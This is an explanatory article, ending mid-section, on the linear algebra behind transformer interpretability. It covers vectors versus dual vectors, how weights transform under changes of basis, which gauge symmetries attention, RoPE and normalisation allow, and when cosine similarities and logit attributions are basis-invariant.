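# Which inner products in a transformer mean anything? Change of basis, dual vectors and cosine similarity in interpretability

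## What is the difference between a pairing and an inner product?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It represents its intermediate results as vectors, which a computer stores as lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers, depends heavily on multiplying these lists together. Researchers usually do this with the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. They might take the dot product of an internal vector with the model's output weights for "Paris" to see how strongly the model favours "Paris" as the next word. They might also take the dot product of two internal vectors to see how similar they are.

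A pairing and an inner product can both be computed as a dot product, but they are different operations. The score for "Paris" is a pairing, because the output weights act as a function and the dot product applies it to the internal vector. Measuring the similarity between two internal vectors requires an inner product, a rule that assigns lengths and angles to the vectors of a space, and researchers usually choose one without saying so. Changing coordinates leaves the pairing unchanged but generally changes the similarity.

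A shopping bill is a pairing of a basket with a price list. If the basket holds 2 kilograms of apples and 3 litres of milk, and the list gives a price per kilogram and a price per litre, then multiplying each amount by its price and adding the results gives the bill. If the shop switches from kilograms to grams, the number for apples is multiplied by 1,000 and their unit price is divided by 1,000, so the bill stays the same. The angle between two baskets, which has no use in shopping, does depend on whether the apples are measured in kilograms or grams.

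### The parts of a transformer

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its token embedding matrix, W_E, has one column of d numbers for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, d is 768. The residual stream is a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to, and it starts with the token's column of W_E. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) writes the stream vector at any depth as the exact sum of the token embedding, any positional embedding, and what each earlier component has added.

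Attention heads move information from one position to another. Take a position with stream vector x, and a source position, the same or earlier, with stream vector y. The head computes a query q = W_Q x, a key k = W_K y and a value v = W_V y. These have far fewer entries than the stream vectors, only 64 each in GPT-2 small. The dot product q^T k is the attention score. The head divides it by the square root of the head's width, then applies a softmax across all the source positions, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. The head uses the results as weights to average the values. It then multiplies this average by a matrix W_O to get a vector with d entries, which it adds to the stream at the position of x.

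The other components are the neurons of the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work at a single position. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream vector with a fixed list r, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies another fixed list w by the result, and adds the product to the stream. The unembedding follows the last layer and is a matrix W_U with one row u for each vocabulary token. The dot product of u with the final stream vector h is that token's logit, and a softmax over all the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

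*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) removes a head's short intermediate lists by multiplying its weight matrices together, which makes the head easier to understand but less efficient to run. The score is x^T W_Q^T W_K y, so it depends on the query and key weights only through W_QK = W_Q^T W_K, the query-key form. What the head adds to the stream depends on the remaining weights only through W_OV = W_O W_V, the output-value map. Both W_QK and W_OV are d × d matrices.

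Elhage and colleagues also describe the stream as having a deeply linear structure. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* agrees that updates to the stream add up, but argues that the stream is not linear with respect to anything that helps researchers much. The algebra of pairings requires only that components add to the stream and that each component begins its reading with a linear map. Most models also normalise the stream vector just before that map, which limits which coordinate changes preserve the model's output but does not affect the definitions.

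### Vectors and dual vectors

Stream vectors form a vector space V, which means that adding two of them or multiplying one by a number gives another stream vector. Activations, token embeddings and everything that heads and neurons add to the stream are elements of V.

A row u of the unembedding has the same length as these, but it acts as a linear function that turns a stream vector h into a number, the logit. Doubling h doubles the logit, and the logit of a sum of vectors is the sum of their logits. A linear function from V to numbers is called a dual vector, and the dual vectors form their own space, V*. The list r of weights that a neuron applies to the stream is also a dual vector, and so is a linear probe, which is a list of weights fitted so that its dot product with an activation predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is in French. The pairing of a dual vector with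 a vector is the number you get by applying the function to the vector.

V and V* have the same dimension, and a computer stores the elements of both as arrays of d numbers, but treating them as one space requires extra structure. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that, in two or more dimensions, the only rule for turning dual vectors into vectors that works consistently in every coordinate system is the one that sends every dual vector to zero.

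The two-dimensional case shows why. Let w be the dual vector that returns the first coordinate, and suppose a rule turned w into some vector (p, s). Changing coordinates from (x, y) to (x, 2y) leaves w unchanged, since the first coordinate is still x. A consistent rule must therefore still give (p, s), but the change turns (p, s) into (p, 2s), so s = 0. Changing from (x, y) to (x, y + x) also leaves w unchanged but turns (p, s) into (p, s + p), so p = 0.

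An inner product takes two vectors of V and returns a number. It is linear in each vector, symmetric, and positive when both are the same nonzero vector. In coordinates it has the form ⟨x, y⟩ = x^T G y for some symmetric matrix G, and the ordinary dot product is the case where G is the identity matrix. The length of x is the square root of ⟨x, x⟩, and the cosine similarity of x and y is ⟨x, y⟩ divided by the product of their lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An inner product also matches each vector x in V with a dual vector Gx in V*, because taking the inner product with x is a linear function on V.

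Interpretability researchers compute cosines between pairs of activations, pairs of keys and pairs of token embeddings, nearly always with G = I. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) points out that similarity and projection both require an inner product, and that training does not determine which one. The training objective depends on the final vectors and the unembedding rows only through the softmax probabilities, and many different choices of these vectors and rows give the same probabilities.

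In everyday usage, people often call a pairing an inner product. *Representational Capacity* (2026), for example, describes the logit as an inner product of h with an unembedding row. For several models that learn W_E and W_U separately, it then computes the cosine between each token's embedding and the same token's unembedding row, and finds the two largely orthogonal. This compares an element of V with an element of V*. The comparison is partly sound, because the numerator of the cosine is a pairing, and a pairing that is zero in one coordinate system is zero in all of them. But whether a cosine is *nearly* zero also depends on the denominator, which multiplies a length in V by a length in V*, and those lengths depend on the analyst's choice of G.

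The two d × d matrices of an attention head also differ in kind. W_QK is a bilinear form, which takes two vectors in V to a number and is linear in each. W_OV is a linear map, which takes one vector in V to another. Every inner product is a bilinear form, but W_QK is generally not an inner product. The score of x against y can differ from the score of y against x, and a vector's score against itself can be negative. In a head of width 64 in a 768-dimensional stream, many nonzero vectors also score zero against every vector.

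### How each object transforms

Let A be any invertible d × d matrix, and let every stream vector h become h' = Ah. We find how each other object transforms by requiring that the numbers the model computes stay the same.

For the unembedding, the demand is u'^T h' = u^T h for every h. Putting in h' = Ah gives u'^T A = u^T, so

u' = A^-T u,

where A^-T is the inverse of A, transposed. Mathematicians call this the contragredient law. It is the price list adjusting to the new units.

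For the attention score, x'^T W'_QK y' must equal x^T W_QK y. Since x = A^-1 x' and y = A^-1 y', the right-hand side is x'^T A^-T W_QK A^-1 y', and so

W'_QK = A^-T W_QK A^-1.

For the output-value map, let z = W_OV y. Both z and y are in V, so z' = Az = A W_OV y = A W_OV A^-1 y', and

W'_OV = A W_OV A^-1.

The matrices that read from the stream (W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_U) are multiplied on the right by A^-1, and those that write to it (W_E and W_O) are multiplied on the left by A. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) proves the attention part in a short lemma. Attention depends on its input only through the query, key and value projections, and inserting A and A^-1 between the input and the weights leaves those projections unchanged. This allows so much freedom in choosing A that, if the query matrix is square and invertible, setting A = W_Q turns it into W_Q A^-1 = I, so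 the change of basis absorbs the query weights entirely.

Conventions differ between papers. Park and colleagues apply A to the unembedding vectors and A^-T to the activations, which is the reverse of the convention here, and Wang stores weights so that the query-key form is W_Q W_K^T. The content is the same, but anyone who copies a formula from one paper into another needs to check which side has the inverse.

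### A worked example in two dimensions

Let a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1) be two activations, let u = (2, 1) be an unembedding row, and let A = diag(3, 1), which triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged.

In the old coordinates the pairings are u·a = 2 + 1 = 3 and u·b = 2 − 1 = 1. The dot product of a and b is 1 − 1 = 0, so their cosine is 0 and they look unrelated.

In the new coordinates, Aa = (3, 1), Ab = (3, −1) and A^-T u = (2/3, 1). The pairings are still 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1, so the logits and softmax probabilities are unchanged. But the dot product of the two activations is now 9 − 1 = 8, and each has length √10, so their cosine has risen from 0 to 8/10 = 0.8. The cosine between u and a also changes, from about 0.95 to about 0.79, because both vectors' lengths change while their pairing stays at 3.

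A list of numbers transforms differently under a change of basis depending on whether it represents a vector or a dual vector. Some models tie their embedding and unembedding, using a single array for both. If a row of that array is (2, 1) and the change of basis multiplies the first coordinate of every vector by 3, the row becomes (6, 1) as an embedding and (2/3, 1) as an unembedding.

The same caution applies to matrices. Let W_QK have rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). The score of a against b is −2, while the score of b against a is 2. After the change of coordinates, the correct matrix A^-T W_QK A^-1 has rows (1/9, 2/3) and (0, 1), and it gives Aa against Ab the same score as before, −2. Transforming W_QK by the law for W_OV would instead give rows (1, 6) and (0, 1), and a score of −10.

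### New coordinates and new weights

There are two ways to read the step from a to Aa, and people often confuse them because the formulas are the same.

On one reading, an analyst redescribes the model. The weight file stays the same, and the analyst writes the same vectors in other coordinates, as one might switch from kilograms to grams. Any invertible A will do, but everything must be transformed to match, including the inner product. The inner product is a bilinear form, so it transforms as G' = A^-T G A^-1. In the example, the old dot product, G = I, becomes G' = diag(1/9, 1). With this G', the inner product of Aa and Ab is 9/9 − 1 = 0, so the vectors are still orthogonal. The cosine of 0.8 appeared only because the calculation used the plain dot product after the coordinates had changed.

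On the other reading, somebody reparameterises the model by changing the numbers in the weight file so that it still computes the same function. The result is a second model with its own native coordinates. An interpretability script that takes plain dot products can report a cosine of 0 from one file and 0.8 from the other, although the two models give the same output on every prompt. The difference is not a bookkeeping error, and the outputs give no reason to prefer either file.

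The architecture limits which reparameterisations are possible. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that in an idealised class of residual networks, every invertible matrix gives an equivalent network whose stream vectors are the original ones multiplied by that matrix. Real transformers allow fewer such changes. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) considers a rotation, where the weights that read the stream can absorb the change completely and normalisation is the only obstacle.

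The freedom is easier to see inside an attention head, where doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every score q^T k unchanged. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows more generally that, for any invertible matrix Λ of the head's width (some position encodings restrict Λ), replacing W_Q by ΛW_Q and W_K by Λ^-T W_K preserves every score and everything downstream. A key is therefore a dual vector for the queries of its head.

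The edited model is a different object even though its outputs are the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that scaling a head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c scales their gradients in opposite directions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change even though the function has not. According to *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), no standard optimiser treats the original and edited models equivalently, so further training can make them diverge. Redescribing a model has none of these effects because it leaves the weights unchanged.

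A gauge transformation is a change of weights that alters a transformer's internal coordinates but none of its outputs, and a quantity is gauge invariant if every such change leaves its value the same. The term comes from physics, where a gauge is a choice of description that no measurement can detect, such as which point in a circuit to count as zero volts. It is used for transformers because their internal coordinates have the same kind of freedom, which *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) calls "analogous to gauge redundancies in physical systems".

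Yao and colleagues conclude that if a reparameterisation changes a measured quantity but preserves the function, that quantity is a property of the particular weights and not of the function they compute. Whether a quantity is unchanged depends on how each object used to calculate it transforms under the reparameterisation.

| Object | Where it lives | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Activation or token embedding h | V | Ah |
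| Unembedding row or probe u | V* | A^-T u |
| Pairing u^T h | numbers | stays the same |
| Query-key form W_QK | bilinear forms on V | A^-T W_QK A^-1 |
| Inner product G | symmetric, positive bilinear forms on V | A^-T G A^-1 |
| Output-value map W_OV | linear maps from V to V | A W_OV A^-1 |
| Query q | the head's query space | Λq |
| Key k | the dual of the head's query space | Λ^-T k |

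## Which changes of basis leave a transformer's outputs unchanged?

The gauge transformations available at a reading point depend on what the network does to the vector next. If the next step is a matrix multiplication, any invertible change of basis is allowed, because the weight matrix can contain the inverse. If the next step is a rotation by token position or a division by the vector's length, it has no weights that could contain an inverse, so the only changes allowed are those that give the same result whether applied before or after that step.

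MLP neurons allow very few changes of basis, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron's input separately. Applying a matrix that mixes neurons before this function gives a different result from applying it after. In *Transformer models are gauge invariant*, van Nierop (2024) lets every weight matrix in a stack of transformer layers change independently and derives which changes keep the outputs fixed. At the neurons, his derivation permits only the identity matrix. This is slightly too strict, because reordering the neurons also keeps the outputs fixed. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a positive factor can also be moved from a neuron's input weights to its output weights.

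### Inside an attention head

In plain attention, the query-key side of a head allows any invertible matrix Λ, with q going to Λq and k to Λ^-T k. The value-output side has a matrix of its own. Replace W_V by MW_V and W_O by W_O M^-1, for any invertible M. The head averages its values with weights a_j, and since averaging is linear, M passes through it:

W_O M^-1 (a_1 Mv_1 + a_2 Mv_2 + …) = W_O (a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + …).

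M and Λ can be chosen independently, and each adds d_h² degrees of freedom in a head of width d_h. Reordering the heads in a layer also leaves its output unchanged, because the layer sums the heads' outputs.

If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the only full-rank matrices that give the same query-key form W_QK are W_Q' = ΛW_Q and W_K' = Λ^-T W_K, where Λ is any invertible matrix. If W_Q' and W_K' give the same W_QK, the rows of W_K' span the same space as the rows of W_K, so W_K' = NW_K for some invertible N. Likewise, W_Q' = ΛW_Q for some invertible Λ. Equating the two query-key forms gives W_Q^T (Λ^T N − I) W_K = 0. Because W_Q and W_K have full rank, Λ^T N must be the identity, so N = Λ^-T.

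Showing that equal outputs imply equal query-key forms is harder, because one head might compensate for a change in another. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that this does not happen for generic weights, meaning all but exceptional ones. The symmetries of a standard attention layer are then exactly the choices of Λ and M for each head and the reordering of heads. Their proof assumes full-rank projection matrices and a condition they call head-wise attention controllability.

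Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, cite an earlier theorem that gives the same group, again for full-rank matrices, provided no two heads in the layer have the same query-key form. A condition like this is necessary because two heads with the same W_QK have the same attention weights. Only the sum of their output-value maps then affects the layer's output, so one could shift part of W_OV from one head to the other without changing that output.

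Wang and Wang count more than 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. A model of that size usually has 12 layers of 12 heads, each 64 wide, so the formula gives 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648, matching their count. This is about 1% of the parameters, but the redundancy affects every coordinate of every query, key and value. In their tests on GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, valid transformations preserved the outputs to machine precision and invalid ones produced large errors. The tests confirm that the listed transformations are symmetries, but the claim that there are no others depends on the proof.

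Many models, including GPT-2, also add a bias vector to each query, key and value. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) shows that the biases must change along with the weights, b_Q to Λb_Q and b_K to Λ^-T b_K, and that the key bias has no effect. Adding a vector c to every key adds the same number, q^T c, to all of a given query's scores, and a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs. For the same reason, adding one vector to every row of the unembedding doesn't change the output of the final softmax. Adding c to every value shifts the head's output by the constant W_O c, because the attention weights sum to one, and the layer's output bias can cancel this shift.

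The group in Wang and Wang's theorem contains only invertible matrices and reorderings, so it does not include these shifts. Adding the same very long vector to every key of a GPT-2 head brings all the cosines between those keys close to 1 without changing the model's predictions.

### Rotary position encoding

RoPE, which most recent open models use, removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups the coordinates of a query or key into pairs, each of which spans a rotary plane. At token position t it rotates plane j by the angle tθ_j, where θ_j is a fixed frequency that differs from plane to plane. Let R(t) be the matrix that rotates all the planes at once. The score of a query at position t against a key at position s is

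(R(t)q)^T R(s)k = q^T R(s − t)k,

so it depends on the positions only through the offset τ = s − t.

Yao and colleagues derive which coordinate changes remain. Suppose q goes to Λq and k to Λ'k. Every score stays the same only if Λ^T R(τ)Λ' = R(τ) for every offset τ. At τ = 0 the rotation is the identity, so Λ' = Λ^-T as in plain attention. Putting this back into the condition gives

R(τ)Λ' = Λ'R(τ) for every τ.

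The matrix that acts on the keys must therefore commute with all the rotations. The set of all such matrices is called the commutant of the rotations.

Complex numbers make the commutant easy to find. Treat each rotary plane as the complex plane, so that rotating plane j means multiplying by e^{iτθ_j}. The part of Λ' that carries plane j into plane i is a 2 × 2 real matrix, and any such matrix has the form z ↦ az + bz̄, where z̄ is the complex conjugate of z. Commuting with the rotations requires

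e^{iτθ_i}(az + bz̄) = a e^{iτθ_j} z + b e^{−iτθ_j} z̄ for every z.

Comparing the two sides shows that a must be zero unless e^{iτθ_i} = e^{iτθ_j} for every offset τ, and b must be zero unless e^{iτθ_i} = e^{−iτθ_j} for every τ. If two planes have different frequencies, neither condition holds, so a and b are both zero and Λ' cannot mix the planes. Within a single plane, the first condition holds and the second does not, so b is zero and Λ' acts as z ↦ az, where a can be any nonzero complex number. This map is a rotation combined with a scaling.

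A RoPE head therefore allows one rotation and one scaling per rotary plane. The change of basis multiplies a plane's keys by a factor r, divides its queries by r, and rotates both by the same angle. This reduces the query-key freedom from d_h² dimensions to d_h, or from 4,096 to 64 in a head of width 64. Wang and Wang find the same group, and Tran and colleagues prove that it is complete for attention with RoPE. The value-output side keeps all d_h² dimensions because RoPE does not act on the values. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads would have 144 × (64 + 4,096) = 599,040 redundant dimensions, about half as many as without RoPE.

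This makes some of the geometry of keys meaningful. The angle between two keys *within one rotary plane* is gauge invariant, since both keys undergo the same rotation and scaling, but the cosine between whole keys is not, because the planes can be scaled by different amounts. In a head of width 4, for example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0) have cosine 0. Tripling the first plane gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), which have cosine 0.8, and dividing the queries' first plane by 3 restores every score. With RoPE, we also can no longer add the same vector c to every key without changing the outputs, because the extra term q^T R(τ)c differs between source positions.

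The result depends on the frequencies being different. Yao and colleagues note that if m planes have the same frequency, any invertible m × m complex matrix can mix them. Some models rotate only part of each head's coordinates. Any invertible change of basis is still allowed in the unrotated part, since every matrix commutes with the identity.

### Shared keys and normalised queries

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share a key head and a value head. Transforming the shared keys by Λ^-T requires applying the same Λ to every query head that uses them, so there is one Λ per key head and, similarly, one M per value head. With 32 query heads, 8 key-value heads and a head width of 128, a RoPE layer has 8 × 128 = 1,024 free dimensions on the query-key side and 8 × 128² = 131,072 on the value-output side. If every query head had its own keys and values, both numbers would be four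 times as large.

*GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing weights at low precision, makes practical use of this count. It considers only rotations, and learns one for each shared value head to suppress the unusually large entries that low-precision formats handle badly. It does not rotate queries and keys, because rotations of separate planes have too few parameters to help. Sharing keys also puts queries from different heads in a group in the same space, so it makes sense to ask whether one is a multiple of another, although the angle between them still depends on the coordinates.

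Query-key normalisation changes the picture again. Some recent models apply RMSNorm to each query and key before RoPE. They divide the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. Let D_q and D_k be the diagonal matrices of these gains, and let q̄ and k̄ be the query and key after the division but before the gains. The score is then

q̄^T D_q R(τ) D_k k̄.

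Each plane can still be rescaled, because the scaling can be applied to the gains without changing W_Q or W_K. If both query gains of a plane are multiplied by r and both of its key gains are divided by r, the factors cancel in the query-key inner product, because a factor shared by both coordinates of a plane commutes with the plane's rotation. If all the heads in a layer share the same gains, they must also share the same r, so each plane has one free scaling for the whole layer rather than one per head.

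The rotation of each plane generally does not survive. The division by length limits what can happen before it to orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) and one overall factor, since no later matrix could correct a change that stretched some directions more than others. To turn the finished query by an angle α within a plane, one would need an orthogonal matrix O before the gains, and new gains D', such that D'O = R(α)D, where D holds the plane's two old gains. Multiplying each side by its own transpose gives

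D'² = R(α)D²R(α)^T.

The left side is diagonal, but the right side is diagonal only if the two old gains have equal size or α is a multiple of 90 degrees. Gains usually start equal, but nothing keeps them equal during training.

The cosine between two queries of such a head is therefore gauge invariant if we take the queries directly from the output of W_Q, before the norm, because only orthogonal matrices and an overall factor can act there. If we take them after the gains, the cosine depends on the coordinates. The same holds for keys.

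### The residual stream

Without normalisation, any invertible matrix A could transform the residual stream, as the transformation laws suggest, but the whole network would have to share the same A. Each component adds its output z to the stream x, and the sum becomes A(x + z) only if both change by the same A. Van Nierop derives this from the skip connections, which carry the stream past each component unchanged. He points out that an extra matrix in every skip connection would allow each layer its own coordinates. *ARO* (2026), a paper on optimisers, likewise finds that the embeddings, all the layers and the output weights must share one rotation. Stream vectors from different depths therefore transform together, unlike the keys of different heads.

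RMSNorm restricts A severely. The layer computes N(x) = √d x/|x|, where |x| is the ordinary length, and multiplies each coordinate by a gain. As a first step, move the gains into the next weight matrix by multiplying its columns by them, and set the gains themselves to 1. If W is the resulting matrix, the next component reads WN(x). After the change of basis it reads W'N(Ax), and the two agree for every x only if

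W'Ax = (|Ax|/|x|) Wx.

The left side is linear in x, so the right side must be too, which requires the ratio |Ax|/|x| to be the same number s for every x. Then |Ax|² = s²|x|² for every x, so A^T A = s²I and A is s times an orthogonal matrix Q. Every such A satisfies the equation with W' = WQ^T.

Model compression research already uses the rotation part of this result. *SliceGPT* (2024) shrinks models by deleting rows and columns of their weight matrices, and its method relies on RMSNorm commuting with orthogonal matrices. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same fact to run models at 4-bit precision, absorbing the gains into adjacent weights before rotating. Absorbing the gains is itself a gauge transformation, since a model with all its gains set to 1 is another setting of the same architecture's weights.

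Scaling the stream by s leaves the outputs exactly unchanged only in an idealised RMSNorm. Real implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, so scaling changes the outputs very slightly unless ε is also multiplied by s². *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that rotations commute with RMSNorm even when ε is included, provided the gain is a single number.

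In a stream of 768 dimensions, RMSNorm reduces the freedom to change basis from 768² = 589,824 dimensions to 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 for rotations, plus one for the scale s. These symmetries still leave individual coordinates arbitrary, but cosines between stream vectors no longer depend on the choice of basis. Absolute lengths depend on s, but ratios of lengths do not, because s is the same throughout the network. A finding that activations are ten times longer at the end of a model than at the start is therefore gauge invariant.

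Analysts have to be careful about where they record activations. Many record them just after a norm, where the gains have already been applied, instead of in the residual stream. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the next weight matrix leaves every output unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two vectors recorded after the norm. The cosine between the corresponding stream vectors stays the same.

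### LayerNorm and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the mean of all the coordinates from each one, which removes the component of x along the all-ones vector (1, 1, …, 1). It then does the same calculation as RMSNorm on the centred vector. On centred vectors, which span d − 1 dimensions, A must again be an orthogonal matrix times a scale. A can change the all-ones component in any way without affecting the outputs, because every part of the network that reads the stream, including the unembedding, does so through a LayerNorm.

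GPT-2, for example, adds a learned position embedding to each token embedding at the start of the stream. Adding 5 to every entry of every position embedding shifts every coordinate of every stream vector by 5, at every depth. This changes no LayerNorm output, but it does change the cosines between stream vectors. In three dimensions, (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2) have a cosine of 0. After the shift they are (6, 4, 5) and (6, 6, 3), with a cosine of about 0.95. Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine gives 0 both before and after the shift, and this centred cosine is gauge invariant.

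van Nierop finds the rotations of the centred part but leaves out the scale and the free component. For GPT-2 he counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions. This equals the 1,179,648 from the attention heads plus 767 × 766/2 = 293,761 rotations of the centred stream. The free component would add tens of thousands more. The output matrices of GPT-2's attention and MLP layers have 12 × (768 + 3,072) = 46,080 columns in total, and the model's predictions do not depend on the all-ones component of any of them.

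Wang and Wang disagree with van Nierop about the whole model. They give its gauge group as a product of separate groups, one for each layer. This product leaves out the residual stream's symmetry, which requires all the layers to share the same rotation. Their theorem can still be complete for a single attention layer, because rotating the stream changes the function each layer computes and leaves only the function of the whole network unchanged.

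A LayerNorm model can also be turned into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs, as in *SliceGPT*. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the conversion, which moves the centring, gains and biases into the neighbouring linear maps. In the converted model, the all-ones direction has no special role, and any rotation of the full stream is allowed.

### Tied embeddings and norms on a component's output

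Two common design choices further restrict the changes of basis allowed on the stream. One is tying the embeddings, which means each row e of the shared array must become both Ae and A^-T e. If the unembedding acted directly on the stream, tying would require A = A^-T, which holds exactly when A is orthogonal, so even absolute lengths would be gauge invariant.

The final norm complicates this. With RMSNorm, the logit of a token is e^T DN(h), where D holds the gains of the final norm. Putting in A = sQ and new gains D', the logits stay the same if

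D' = QDQ^T/s.

The scale s is again free, because the final gains can absorb it. But D' must be diagonal, and if the old gains all differ in size, QDQ^T is diagonal only when Q permutes the coordinates and flips some of their signs. A tied model therefore loses the continuous rotations, unless its final gains are all equal or we first store the unembedding as a separate array. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so the 293,761 rotations van Nierop counts for its stack of layers are generally not available for the complete model with a single shared array.

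A norm on a component's *output* has a similar effect. Some models normalise this output and apply gains before adding it to the stream. No weight matrix comes between the gains and the addition, so the gains can't be absorbed into one. The new update must equal sQ times the old one, and the calculation used for normalised queries then requires QD²Q^T to be diagonal, where D now holds the output gains. If those gains differ in size, only permutations and sign flips remain, along with the overall scale. The original transformer design, which normalises the sum of the stream and the update, imposes the same restriction between layers.

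In models like these, a statement about a single coordinate, such as that it is far larger than the rest, can be gauge invariant. In the others, training may still favour some coordinates over the rest. Neither design choice affects the result for cosines. Permutations and sign flips are orthogonal, so any cosine that is invariant under all rotations is also invariant under them.

| Reading point | Allowed changes | Is the cosine between two vectors gauge invariant? |
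|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, plain attention | Any invertible matrix; keys can also shift together | No |
| Queries and keys, RoPE | A rotation and a scaling of each rotary plane | Only within one plane |
| Queries and keys, before query-key normalisation | Orthogonal matrices and one scale | Yes |
| Values | Any invertible matrix | No |
| Residual stream, no normalisation | Any invertible matrix | No |
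| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Orthogonal matrices and one scale | Yes |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | The same on the centred part; the all-ones component is free | After centring |
| Stream vector after a norm's gains | Includes separate rescaling of each coordinate | No |

### The inner product that normalisation supplies

RMSNorm's formula uses the ordinary Euclidean length, which gives the residual stream an inner product that the rest of the network does not provide. If cosines computed from x^T Gy, with a fixed matrix G, are to stay the same under every allowed change of basis, then Q^T GQ must be a multiple of G for every orthogonal Q. Because a rotation can take any direction to any other, x^T Gx must be the same for every unit vector x, so G must be a multiple of the identity. The dot product is therefore the only fixed choice, up to scale.

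No fixed inner product on the keys of a plain attention head keeps its value under every change of basis that leaves the head's outputs unchanged. Yao and colleagues prove this by multiplying all the keys by a number c, which multiplies any bilinear form on them by c². Only the zero form keeps its value for every c.

This result justifies using cosines to compare vectors in the residual stream, but it does not show that the network computes with them. RMSNorm computes the length of one vector at a time. An attention head compares the stream vectors at two positions, but it uses W_QK, which generally does not define an inner product.

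Angles affect the computation in one limited way, by changing the length that the next norm divides by. When a component adds z to the stream x, the new squared length is |x|² + |z|² + 2x^T z, so two vectors of length 10 add up to one of length 20 if they are parallel and about 14.1 if they are orthogonal. The angle between an update and the stream vector therefore affects how strongly later components read everything at that position. No such step involves the angle between activations from two different prompts, which interpretability researchers often report.

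An invariant cosine can also be misleading about what later layers read. Suppose that, in a two-dimensional stream, every later component reads only the second coordinate. The activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 99/101, or about 0.98, yet after RMSNorm the later components read about 0.14 from one and −0.14 from the other. The cosine is high because the activations share a large first coordinate, which no later component reads. That coordinate is still not a gauge freedom, because changing it changes the activation's length and therefore how much RMSNorm scales the second coordinate.

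There are also alternatives to the dot product if G may depend on the weights. For instance, G = W_U^T W_U compares two final stream vectors by their dot products with the unembedding rows. When the basis changes by A, this G becomes A^-T G A^-1, as an inner product should, so its cosines don't change under any rotation or scaling of an RMSNorm stream. They generally differ from the cosines of the plain dot product, and gauge invariance gives no reason to prefer either set.

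## Which products need no inner product?

Pairing a dual vector with a vector needs no inner product, because a change of basis alters their coordinates in ways that cancel. Most of the numbers researchers use to trace how a model reaches a prediction are such pairings.

| Number | Dual vector | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference between tokens i and j | u_i − u_j | Final activation h |
| Input to an MLP neuron | The neuron's input weights r | Activation h |
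| Neuron's direct effect on a logit difference | u_i − u_j | The neuron's output weights w |
| Probe score | Probe weights β | Activation h |
| Attribution patching estimate | Gradient g of an output measure | Difference between two activations |
| Weight between two features in circuit tracing | The later feature's read vector | The earlier feature's write vector |

Attention scores need no inner product either, but they come from a bilinear form on two vectors and not from a pairing.

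A pairing can stay the same under every change of basis and still not be gauge invariant, because other changes to a model's parameters also leave its predictions the same. A single logit is the most familiar example.

### Logits and the softmax shift

The softmax gives token i the probability exp(u_i^T h) / Σ_j exp(u_j^T h). If we add the same vector c to every unembedding row u_i, every logit changes by c^T h. The factor exp(c^T h) then cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the probabilities stay the same.

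With the activations held fixed, the rows have no other freedom. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens removes the denominator, and taking the logarithm gives

log(p_i / p_j) = (u_i − u_j)^T h.

If two sets of unembedding rows give the same probabilities for activations that span V, they agree on (u_i − u_j)^T h for all of those activations. They therefore have the same differences u_i − u_j, which means that one set is the other with a common vector added to every row. Adding this vector can change a single logit but not a logit difference, so only the difference is gauge invariant.

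If three tokens have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the activation is h = (1, 2), the logits are 1, 2 and 0. Adding c = (10, −3) to every row changes the logits to 5, 6 and 4 but leaves the probabilities the same.

The shift causes trouble when researchers split a logit among the model's components. If we hold the final norm's divisor fixed, a component that adds z to the stream contributes u_i^T z to the logit of token i. For z = (1, 0), the contributions in the example are 1, 0 and 0 before the shift and 11, 10 and 10 after it. A researcher using the unshifted weights would conclude that the component ignores the second token, while one using the shifted weights would conclude that the component strongly promotes it. Both would find that the component raises the first token's logit by 1 relative to the second's, and only such differences affect the output.

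One remedy, used in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), is to subtract the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row. Each token's logit is then measured relative to the average over the vocabulary, so any vector c added to every row cancels. Adding c does not change log-probabilities either, but they are not linear in h, so they cannot be split exactly into contributions from components.

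### Neurons, probes, gradients and features

An MLP neuron applies its nonlinear function to r^T h, plus a bias if the model has one. When a norm comes before the neuron, r should include the norm's gains.

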